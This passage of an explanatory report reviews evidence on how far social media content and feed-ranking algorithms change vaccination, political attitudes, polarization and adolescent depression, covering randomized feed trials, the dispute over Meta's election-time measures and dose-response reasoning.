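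Two trials in the United States and France give tighter limits. In *The Impact of Large-Scale Social Media Advertising Campaigns on COVID-19 Vaccination*, Ho, Breza and colleagues (2023) tested ad campaigns on millions of Facebook users during the Omicron wave. They found no effect on vaccination decisions and could rule out an increase in first doses of more than 0.16 percentage points in the United States and 0.021 in France. Multiplying Athey and colleagues' average effect of 0.55 points by the conversion rate of 0.6 would give an increase of 0.33 points among people who saw the ads, about twice the American limit and 16 times the French one. The comparison is rough because people still unvaccinated during the Omicron wave were probably harder to persuade than the general public a year earlier.

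Facebook ads can change behavior in other circumstances. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* tested videos in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. The videos reached about 12 million users before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas. In phone location data, the distance people traveled in the three days before each holiday fell by about one percentage point more in counties with heavy advertising than in those with light advertising. The share of people who left home on the holiday itself did not change. Staying home for a weekend is an easier request than getting vaccinated, and people had to act on it within days.

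All these campaigns tried to persuade people to act. Discouraging headlines might affect behavior more, because someone who becomes unsure about a vaccine can simply do nothing. But some people who hesitated in February 2021 may have gotten vaccinated in May, and Allen and colleagues' estimate does not distinguish people who delayed from people who never got vaccinated.

### How the total changes with the assumptions

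The next table starts from the 5.3 million changed intentions and varies two assumptions. The rows vary the share of views that affect people as much as reading the headline in a survey did, assuming the other views have no effect. The columns vary how many vaccinations are lost for each changed intention. Apart from the 0.6, the values are illustrative.

| Share of views with the full effect | 0.6 vaccinations lost per changed intention | 0.3 | 0.1 |
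|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 million | 1.6 million | 530,000 |
| 50% | 1.6 million | 800,000 | 270,000 |
| 25% | 800,000 | 400,000 | 130,000 |

The largest number is 24 times the smallest, although both use the same headlines and view counts. These assumptions would not change the 46-fold difference between unflagged and flagged links if they applied equally to both. The finding that unflagged links did more damage is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of 3 million people. Flagged links would have done equal damage only if the harm per view of a flagged link, relative to that of an unflagged link, were about 46 times what the researchers estimated.

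The total could also be too low, because Allen and colleagues' data covered only links and left out videos, photos and text posts on Facebook. VaccineNation reports that the result is a "lower bound" for this reason. But the total could still be too high if the effect per view was overestimated, since the missing posts would not necessarily make up the difference.

### Which views to subtract

According to *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024), the 2.28 points covers only the links that the model predicted would lower intentions to get vaccinated. Many of the 2.7 billion views may have been of links that encouraged vaccination. Suppose someone saw one headline that lowered their intention by a point and another that raised it by a point. Without the first, they would have been a point more willing, so it makes sense to ignore the second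 when estimating the effect of skeptical content. But the second should be counted when estimating the effect of all the vaccine links on Facebook. That effect could be much smaller or even positive.

The estimate also assumes that people would not have seen the same stories elsewhere. That might be reasonable for an obscure website whose readers come mostly from Facebook. It is more doubtful for a major newspaper's report on a doctor's death, which people could have heard about from other news outlets or friends. If half the people who saw the headline on Facebook would have seen it elsewhere, removing it from Facebook would prevent only about half of its estimated effect.

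Finally, Allen and colleagues estimated the effect of the content without separating out the views that Facebook's recommender caused. Facebook deliberately ranked flagged links lower, which may partly explain why they got so few views, so the recommender may have prevented harm from those links. If it caused one in ten of the views of unflagged skeptical links, and those views had the average effect, it would account for about 300,000 of the 3 million people. If a chronological feed would have shown people more of these links, the recommender increased the number of people who got vaccinated.

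## Experiments that change people's feeds

Allen and colleagues measured the effect of headlines on one group of people and counted how often another group viewed headlines. Other researchers have changed real users' feeds at random and then surveyed them, so they measured exposure and its effect in the same people.

### What random assignment measures

If a computer decides at random who receives an altered feed, people's tastes don't determine which group they are in. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average before the change. If their views differ afterwards, the cause is either the feed or chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

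The standard estimate is the intention-to-treat effect, the average outcome of everyone assigned to the new feed minus that of everyone assigned to the old one. It includes people who ignored their assignment, because people who put up with an unfamiliar feed may differ from people who don't. This makes the effect look smaller. If 80 of every 100 people assigned to a new feed use it, and it changes their scores by 5 points, the intention-to-treat effect is 4 points.

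People who leave the study can also distort the result. If a feed annoys the angriest participants until they quit, the remaining group will be less angry on average even if the feed calmed no one, so researchers check whether similar people dropped out of each group.

Many of these trials report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

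Like the trials of quitting social media that Felton describes, these trials cannot show how a platform affected people when they first joined or what happens to people outside the trial.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Two of the largest trials came from a project in which academics worked with Meta during the 2020 US presidential election. Both trials ran from 24 September to 23 December. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis.

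In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in affective polarization (dislike of the opposing party's supporters), polarization on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

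The chronological feed changed several things at once, and some of the changes could have offset each other. If untrustworthy and uncivil posts both make people more hostile, a feed with more untrustworthy posts and fewer uncivil ones might have no overall effect. The result is therefore good evidence about the effect of replacing one feed with the other, but weaker evidence about the effect of either kind of post.

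*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested a narrower change on 23,377 Facebook users. For the treatment group, Facebook moved down all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7 percent of what the control group saw (143 of 267 posts in a typical day), compared with 36.2 percent for the treatment group (92 of 255 posts).

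The researchers found no effects on eight outcomes, including affective polarization, extreme views and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. None of the 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

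One possible reason is that the change removed few of the posts most likely to matter. Political posts made up 6.9 percent of the median Facebook user's feed. If that share also applied to the 51 like-minded posts removed each day, only three or four of them were political. The number of uncivil posts per day fell by just 1.24, from about 8.4 to 7.2.

Many people could also have been affected even though the average effects were small. When planning the trial, Nyhan and colleagues calculated that a sample of about this size could detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in the votes of likely voters, or 16 people per 1,000. The trial would probably have missed a change of 5 per 1,000, which would amount to 500,000 people among 100 million voters.

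For ethical reasons, they also chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and they acknowledge that an increase might polarize people more than a reduction depolarizes them. They could not measure how years of Facebook use had already affected people's views, although they found no sign that the effect of the reduction depended on how long someone had been a member.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

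Facebook was also changing its ranking for everyone else during both trials. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" changes around the election, some of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. These changes altered the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used as their control condition, but Guess and colleagues did not report them.

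The criticism is mainly about what people saw. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which makes Facebook's algorithm seem to protect people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after election day. They argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

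A rough correction assumes that the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 percent. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the same number of total posts in the ranked feed included about 59. Without the changes, it would have included about 78. The ranked feed would still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but by 22 percent instead of 41 percent.

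This correction could be too large, because it assumes the changes applied for the whole trial, but more than a third of the trial came before the election. It could also be too small. Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged while the changes were in place, which would have hidden part of their effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently.

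The public knows little about when each measure applied. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked memo from the congressional investigation into the attack on the US Capitol. Jackson helped write the memo, which covers 12 of the 63 measures. One measure demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud until 30 November. Another demoted likely hate speech and incitement in proportion to its software's confidence score, until Facebook withdrew it in early December. Facebook brought both back after the attack on 6 January.

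According to Jackson, the original researchers stand by their process and results, and say they warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their article acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

The dispute does not undermine the finding that switching feeds left attitudes unchanged in those three months. But it makes that finding risky to apply to an ordinary year, because the trial may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of the ranked one. This problem affects Nyhan and colleagues' trial less, since both of its groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably affected both.

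### Four experiments on an imitation of YouTube

Researchers without a platform's cooperation can build their own platform. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans in total.

In the first three experiments, each person watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Half the participants saw two recommendations on each side of the issue. For the other half, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube. People watched for an average of 23 minutes and answered questions about the issue a week before watching and immediately afterwards.

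The slanted recommendations led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives 12 points less often. They had little effect on opinions, which the researchers scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The exceptions were in one of the two minimum wage experiments, where the recommendations moved opinions in the conservative direction by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

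The three experiments had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on the experiment. The gun control questions had five possible answers, so moving one step on every question changes a person's score by 0.25. The average score would therefore change by 0.02 if 8 percent of people moved one step on every question, and by 0.04 if 16 percent did.

Effects far smaller than this could matter for a count of people harmed. If the slanted recommendations had moved one person in a hundred from one end of the scale to the other, the average would have moved by only 0.01, and the experiments would probably have missed it. In the invented example at the start of this report, one view in 100,000 harms someone. At that rate, five views per person would move the average by at most 0.00005, which is 1/400 of the smallest effect these experiments could reliably detect.

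The difference in exposure was also small. A participant made at most four choices, so a change of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to between a quarter and half of one video per person. The starting video had a bigger effect on opinions. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those the researchers started on a conservative video ended up more conservative in their opinions than those started on a liberal video. Across the studies, the estimates of this effect were as much as two or three times the smallest effect of recommendations that the studies could have detected. The videos could evidently persuade people, but the recommendations changed too little of what people watched to persuade them much.

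The fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, tested the rabbit hole idea directly. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed about the same. Moderates' opinions depended on which side the videos took, but the increasing extremity had no detectable effect on anyone.

Liu and colleagues consider 23 minutes a fair test because the median exposure in a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal was 101 seconds. They acknowledge that they could not detect the effects of months of viewing or effects confined to a small, susceptible group. They also had trouble finding enough participants, and suspect that if the true effects are smaller than their limits, controlled experiments may never detect them.

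### Moving hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a trial on X that targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. The researchers recruited 1,256 American users in July and August 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed and sent it to a server. There, a language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

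The first three days were a baseline. For the next seven, the extension changed the feeds of the treatment groups. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds the extension left in their original order.

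Participants rated their warmth towards supporters of the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Short surveys inside the feed also found that seeing more hostile posts made people about 5 points angrier out of 100, and seeing fewer made them less angry by about the same amount. The survey after the trial found no significant effect on emotions.

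Participants probably did not tailor their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted, since 74 percent said they noticed no effect from the extension. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned against generalizing the size of the effect, because the trial took place at a heated point in an election campaign among people whose feeds were already full of politics. The researchers admitted only users whose feeds contained at least 5 percent political or social content.

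Piccardi and colleagues also changed exposure much more than the Facebook trials. Their first experiment removed about 15 hostile posts a day, whereas Nyhan and colleagues reduced uncivil posts by 1.24. The definitions and platforms differ, but the gap is large enough to plausibly explain why only one trial found an effect.

### A rough effect per post

The viewing figures allow an estimate of the effect per post. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which 10.6 percent were hostile. The first experiment cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91.2 percent, and the second raised it by 23.1 percent. The table applies these percentages to the overall averages.

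| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts a day without the change | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Change per day | −15.3 | +3.9 |
| Change over seven days | −107 | +27 |
| Change in warmth | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Effect per post | 0.020 degrees | 0.092 degrees |
| 95 percent interval for the effect per post | 0.001 to 0.038 | 0.006 to 0.177 |

Each added post seems to have had between four and five times the effect of each removed post. This could be because the added posts all matched the user's politics, and because the extension placed them at random positions in the feed, where people may have noticed them more. Alternatively, the dose-response curve may get steeper, so that the twentieth hostile post in a day has more effect than the fifth.

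The data are too imprecise to support any of these explanations. The two intervals overlap between 0.006 and 0.038 degrees, so the same effect per post could have produced both results. The two estimates differ by 0.072 degrees, with an interval from about −0.015 to 0.159. Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in nine. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the number of posts as exactly known.

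The estimate also depends on whether we count posts seen or posts moved. The extension moved an average of 85.4 hostile posts down each person's feed per day and 10.9 up. These numbers are far larger than the changes in how many hostile posts people saw, probably because people never scrolled to many of those positions. Dividing by posts moved gives 0.004 degrees for each post moved down and 0.033 for each post moved up.

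Neither estimate can be extended to a long period. At 0.020 degrees per post, seeing 16.7 hostile posts a day for a year would lower someone's warmth by about 120 degrees on a 100-degree scale, so either the effect fades or later posts add less.

The estimates also don't give a probability of harm, because an average change does not show how many people changed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

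*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 whose results can be expressed as numbers of people. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used X's default ranked feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one for each starting feed. In each, the researchers compared people assigned to switch to the other feed with people assigned to stay.

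Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political views by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). The index combined policy priorities, opinions on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and attitudes to the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party identification.

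Three of the outcomes were yes-or-no measures, so percentage points translate directly into people. The changes per 1,000 below come from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed | Change per 1,000 from switching on (95 percent interval) | Change per 1,000 from switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +55 (8 to 102) | −10 |
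| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +74 (18 to 130) | −8 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +37 (5 to 70) | +2 |

None of the changes from switching the algorithm off was significant. Switching it on led one extra person in every 18 to consider the Trump investigations unacceptable, with an interval from about one in 10 to one in 125. Without the switch, about 804 of every 1,000 people would not have held that view, so switching persuaded about 7 percent of them if it pushed nobody the other way. The experiment cannot show whether a new opinion about a criminal investigation counts as harm.

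People who switched to the ranked feed also scored 4.7 percentage points higher on an index of how far they shared Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime. This result does not show how many people changed. A person can score 0, one third, two thirds or 1 on the index, so the same average increase could come from 47 people per 1,000 moving from the bottom to the top or from 141 per 1,000 moving up by one third.

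The 55 per 1,000 also applies only to people who had been using the chronological feed. In a population of a million active users with the same split as the sample, 240,000 would be on that feed. Switching them all to the ranked feed would lead about 13,000 more people to reject the investigations, with an interval of roughly 2,000 to 24,000. The other 760,000 already have the ranked feed, so applying the rate to the whole million, which gives 55,000, would overstate the effect.

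The effect was probably uneven even among chronological users. The changes came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

### New accounts or different users

An effect in only one direction is surprising, because one might expect removing the algorithm to undo what adding it did. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not by themselves prove that the groups differ, so the two estimates should be compared directly. For the overall index, the effect of having the algorithm differs between the two experiments by about 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24 calculated from the published figures, and chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. For the Trump question alone, the same calculation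 gives a difference that chance could reasonably explain.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises from the accounts people follow. As Milli and colleagues also pointed out, people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore still sees posts from many of the accounts they found through it.

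The experiment supports part of this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, and people who switched it off did not unfollow them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed after the experiment was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who stayed. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment.

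The experiment did not separately test whether these follows changed anyone's opinions. The ranked feed also showed people conservative posts directly, and those posts might have had the same effect even if nobody had followed a new account. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give people the ranked feed but prevent them from following anyone new.

Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the two groups of users differ. People chose their original feed, and choosing the chronological one took some effort. Those who chose it were slightly older and were more likely to be white, to be college graduates (63 percent compared with 56) and to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But people who seek out a chronological feed may also, for example, want more control and react differently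 to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

If the first explanation is right, the Facebook trials could have found no effect even if the algorithm had changed people's views years earlier, because the chronological feed still included the friends, groups and pages the algorithm had helped them find. Every trial that switches an algorithm off would then be a poor guide to its total effect. If the second explanation is right, the figure of 55 per 1,000 applies to an unusual minority and is weak evidence of how the algorithm affected everyone else.

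The finding on affective polarization is more compatible with the trial by Piccardi and colleagues than it first appears. Milli and colleagues found that hostile political tweets were only somewhat more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so switching feeds changes a user's exposure to hostility far less than removing nine tenths of it does.

### Redesigned feeds on several platforms

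The longest of these trials tested several redesigned algorithms at once. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. They held a competition for three of the designs and chose two more themselves:

- One moved up posts and comments that software rated as "bridging", for instance because they showed compassion or curiosity.
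- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- One replaced political posts with posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both sides to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five designs reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Individually, only the design that also moved down toxic posts (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044) had significant effects. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, well-being, empathy for other groups or knowledge of the news.

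The evidence for the overall reduction in polarization is modest. The reduction only just met the usual standard of statistical significance, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes. But the estimated effects were in the same direction for all five designs, and the researchers had planned, before seeing any results, to combine them.

The 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' trial is a change in warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar, but it is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, and part of it came from people cooling towards their own side. The effect on warmth towards opponents in Stray and colleagues' trial was therefore smaller than 1.5 degrees, even though that trial lasted much longer.

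One reason may be that the extension worked only on desktop computers. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only through its website, whereas people could join the later trial with as little as 30 percent of their social media use on a desktop. Someone at that minimum would have seen an unaltered feed 70 percent of the time. The designs also differed, and none tried to remove nearly all hostile posts.

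Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that the designs caused different kinds of people to leave, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the results describe only the minority who were willing to keep the extension and fill in surveys for months.

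Participants with redesigned feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly in the groups that saw added news or posts challenging stereotypes. They spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A design that reduces one harm could therefore increase another, which an estimate based only on polarization would miss.

The trial compared each platform's usual ranking with an alternative designed to be better. It therefore estimates how much polarization a platform could avoid by changing its ranking, not how much its current ranking adds compared with a chronological feed.

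*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a more recent experiment in which researchers controlled the ranking itself. They ran it on Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders build their own feeds. The alternative ranking gave users a more accurate idea of what others consider normal, without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers propose that feeds influence people mainly by distorting their sense of what others think. If so, trials that measure only people's own opinions may miss an early stage of the harm.

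## How harm varies with repetition, hours and time

Each trial of an altered feed measured an effect at one or two levels of exposure, but many people see far more or far less than the participants did. To estimate a total for everyone, a researcher has to assume a dose-response curve. Assuming a straight line can give impossible results. For example, multiplying the effect per post in Piccardi and colleagues' trial on X over a year gives a fall of 120 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

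### Four curves through the same point

Suppose an experiment finds that watching 100 harmful videos in a year harms 1 percent of people. Several curves could pass through this point:

- On a straight line, each video adds the same risk.
- On a diminishing curve, each video adds less risk than the one before.
- On a threshold curve, there is no risk below some number of videos, here 50. Above it, the risk is 1 percent however many more someone watches.
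- On an S-shaped curve, the risk rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

The table applies these curves to an invented platform with a million users, of whom 900,000 watch 10 harmful videos a year and 100,000 watch 1,000. The last column assumes that the recommender supplies half of the heavy users' videos and none of the light users'. For *n* videos, the diminishing curve is proportional to the logarithm of *n* + 1, and the S-shaped curve is 10 × *n*² / (*n*² + 300²) percent.

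| Curve | Risk at 10 videos | Risk at 1,000 videos | People harmed | Harmed because of the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.1% | 10% | 10,900 | 5,000 |
| Diminishing | 0.52% | 1.5% | 6,200 | 150 |
| Threshold | 0% | 1% | 1,000 | 0 |
| S-shaped | 0.01% | 9.2% | 9,300 | 1,800 |

The average user watches 109 videos, close to the number in the experiment, so a researcher might apply the 1 percent risk to everyone and estimate 10,000 people harmed. That estimate would be about right if the straight line were correct, but ten times too high if the threshold were correct.

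The recommender's share varies even more, because it depends on how steep the curve is between 500 and 1,000 videos. Light users make up about three quarters of the people harmed under the diminishing curve, but about 1 percent under the S-shaped curve.

### Repeating a statement

Psychologists have measured part of such a curve in experiments on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Most of these experiments repeated statements three times or fewer, but Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated them up to 27 times in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*.

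Participants saw trivia statements, such as one about how long giraffes are pregnant, for four seconds at a time and rated how interesting they were. A week later, they rated the truth of the same statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The final samples were small, with 51 people in the first experiment and 57 in the second.

| Times shown a week earlier | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
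|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first showing raised the average rating by 0.62 points. The next eight raised it by another 0.52 points, or about 0.07 each. The last 18 added only 0.09 points, or 0.005 each, and that increase was not statistically significant. The first showing had nearly ten times the effect of each of the next eight, and more than 100 times the effect of each of the last 18.

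A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line in both experiments, as Hassan and Barber had predicted. They based their prediction on the theory that repetition makes a statement easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. Each repetition probably adds less ease than the one before.

Multiplying the effect of one showing by 27 would predict a rise of 16.7 points, which is impossible on a six-point scale. The actual rise was 1.23 points, about a fourteenth as much. Conversely, dividing 1.23 by 27 would underestimate the effect on people who saw a statement once by the same factor.

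A count of views is therefore not enough to estimate the total effect. If 27 million people each see a claim once, and it affects them as the trivia did, their ratings rise by a combined 16.7 million points. If one million people each see it 27 times, which is the same number of views, the combined rise is 1.2 million points.

The trivia experiments cannot show how much Allen and colleagues overestimated the number of vaccine refusals by adding up the effects of separate links. Those links had different headlines, and a new headline may add information that an exact repetition does not.

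In most of the earlier experiments that Hassan and Barber describe, later repetitions added less to belief. One found no significant gains after the second session, while two others found shrinking gains up to four and nine repetitions. In another, people read a newspaper interview that repeated a claim about small loans up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which reduced their belief. A review of advertising experiments found that attitudes improved for up to about ten exposures and then worsened. Further repetition can therefore reduce the effect when people notice the attempt to persuade them.

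The trivia experiments differ from a social media feed in other ways too. Participants had to look at every statement, and the statements were obscure facts on which few people had an opinion to defend. All the repetitions came in a single session of about an hour, and Hassan and Barber expect repetitions spread over a longer period to have more effect.

The effect of one showing was probably also larger than usual, at 0.59 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.88 in the second. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an effect of 0.37, after correcting for signs that small studies tended to report larger effects. They also found that the effect depended on what people were doing when they first saw a statement and how long it stayed on screen.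 Hassan and Barber's experiments are therefore a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the size of the effect for someone scrolling through a feed.

### Hours of use and depression

Research on adolescents' mental health usually measures exposure in hours a day. *Time Spent on Social Media and Risk of Depression in Adolescents* (Liu, Kamper-DeMarco and colleagues, 2022) combined 26 studies of 55,340 people. In the only five studies with enough detail to estimate a dose-response curve, each additional hour of social media use a day was associated with 13 percent higher odds of depression (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 17 percent).

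The odds are the share of people with depression divided by the share without it. If 20 percent of adolescents who don't use social media are depressed, their odds are 0.25. One hour a day raises the odds by 13 percent to 0.2825, which means 22 percent would be depressed. At five hours a day, about 32 percent would be. The article describes the result as a 13 percent increase in risk, but in this example the risk rises by only 10 percent, from 20 to 22 percent.

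The researchers found no sign that the relation was curved on the scale they used. This is weak evidence for a straight line, because there were only five studies and their results differed greatly. *Time Spent on Social Media Applications in Relation to Depressive Symptoms* (2025), a study of young adults, instead found a J-shaped curve for social media use overall. In separate analyses of messaging apps and content apps, the likelihood of symptoms rose with hours for both, with no clear evidence of a bend in either curve. The shape can therefore depend on which activities researchers count as social media use.

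*Effects of Social Media Use on Youth and Adolescent Mental Health* (2025) summarizes a review in which 82.6 percent of articles linked social media use to depression, but only 13 percent noted a dose-response relation with depression and anxiety. Some of the other articles may not have tested for one.

Studies that follow the same people over time provide better evidence. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) analyzed annual surveys of 1,195 young people recruited through Melbourne schools in 2012. From ages 12 to 18, participants reported their daily time on social media, and the researchers compared this with their mental health a year later. Among those who reported more than two hours a day, 6.3 more per 100 (2.7 to 9.9) had high depressive symptoms than among those who reported less than one hour. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

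The study calls this a small increase, but if social media caused all of it, there would be one extra case a year for every 16 adolescents in the higher-use group, with an interval from one in 10 to one in 37. That would be a very large number of people in a country where many adolescents spend more than two hours a day on social media. The result does not give a risk per hour, because someone in the higher-use group could be using social media for two and a half hours a day or for eight.

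### What hours leave out

Hours online and depression could be correlated because depression leads people to spend more time online. Asking about social media a year before asking about depression reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A 13-year-old whose mood is beginning to worsen might spend more time online one year and reach the cutoff for depression the next.

Researchers can examine both directions by repeating the surveys and separating lasting differences between people from changes within the same person. They can then test whether someone who uses social media more than usual one year feels worse than usual the next, and whether feeling worse predicts more use. Remondi, La Tona and colleagues (2026) used a model of this kind in *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms*, but they studied problematic use rather than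 hours of use.

Errors in self-reported time can also bias the estimated risk per hour. If everyone reports twice as many hours as they actually spend, the risk per reported hour is half the risk per actual hour. Random errors tend to flatten the slope because they mix heavy and light users together. But if depressed people overestimate their hours more than others do, the slope could be too steep, or a relation could appear where none exists.

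Even an accurate measure of time would be a poor measure of recommended content. An hour on a phone might include messages from friends, videos the user searched for and videos the recommender chose. A change in ranking could double the number of harmful videos in that hour without changing the time spent. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* (2026), a two-week diary study of 200 children aged 10 to 14, found that rising depressive symptoms were related to how strongly children reacted to comparing themselves with people who seemed better off, rather than to how much they used social media.

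Hours are a more useful measure of exposure when time itself causes the harm, such as by reducing sleep. In the 2025 study of young adults, those who used content apps for more than 24 hours a week had 63 percent higher odds of taking longer to fall asleep. If staying up late were the cause, the content would matter less, and a researcher could multiply the risk per hour by the hours the recommender adds, provided those hours affected sleep as much as other hours of use. But the study surveyed people only once, so people who had trouble sleeping may have used the apps more because they were awake longer.

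### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006, so economists could study its effect without relying on how much each student chose to use it. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined these opening dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students.

The study used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of students with poor mental health rises from 20 to 24 percent at colleges that get Facebook, and from 15 to 17 percent over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. The estimated effect is the first rise minus the second, or 2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both shares would have risen by the same number of points without Facebook, an assumption known as parallel trends.

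Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25 percent, or one extra case for every 50 students. They inferred the extra cases from the index. To convert one measure to the other, they gave a separate group of more than 500 students both the survey questions and a standard depression questionnaire.

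The effect tended to be larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics predicted a higher risk of mental illness. Applying the average effect to a population with fewer such students would overestimate the total harm.

Braghieri and colleagues also estimated a dose-response curve, with the dose measured in semesters of access to Facebook at college. In early 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had had access for one semester and a final-year student for more than three. Such comparisons showed that the harm increased with the length of access. Five semesters raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by about 32 percent and of being in therapy for depression by about 50 percent, both relative increases from low starting levels.

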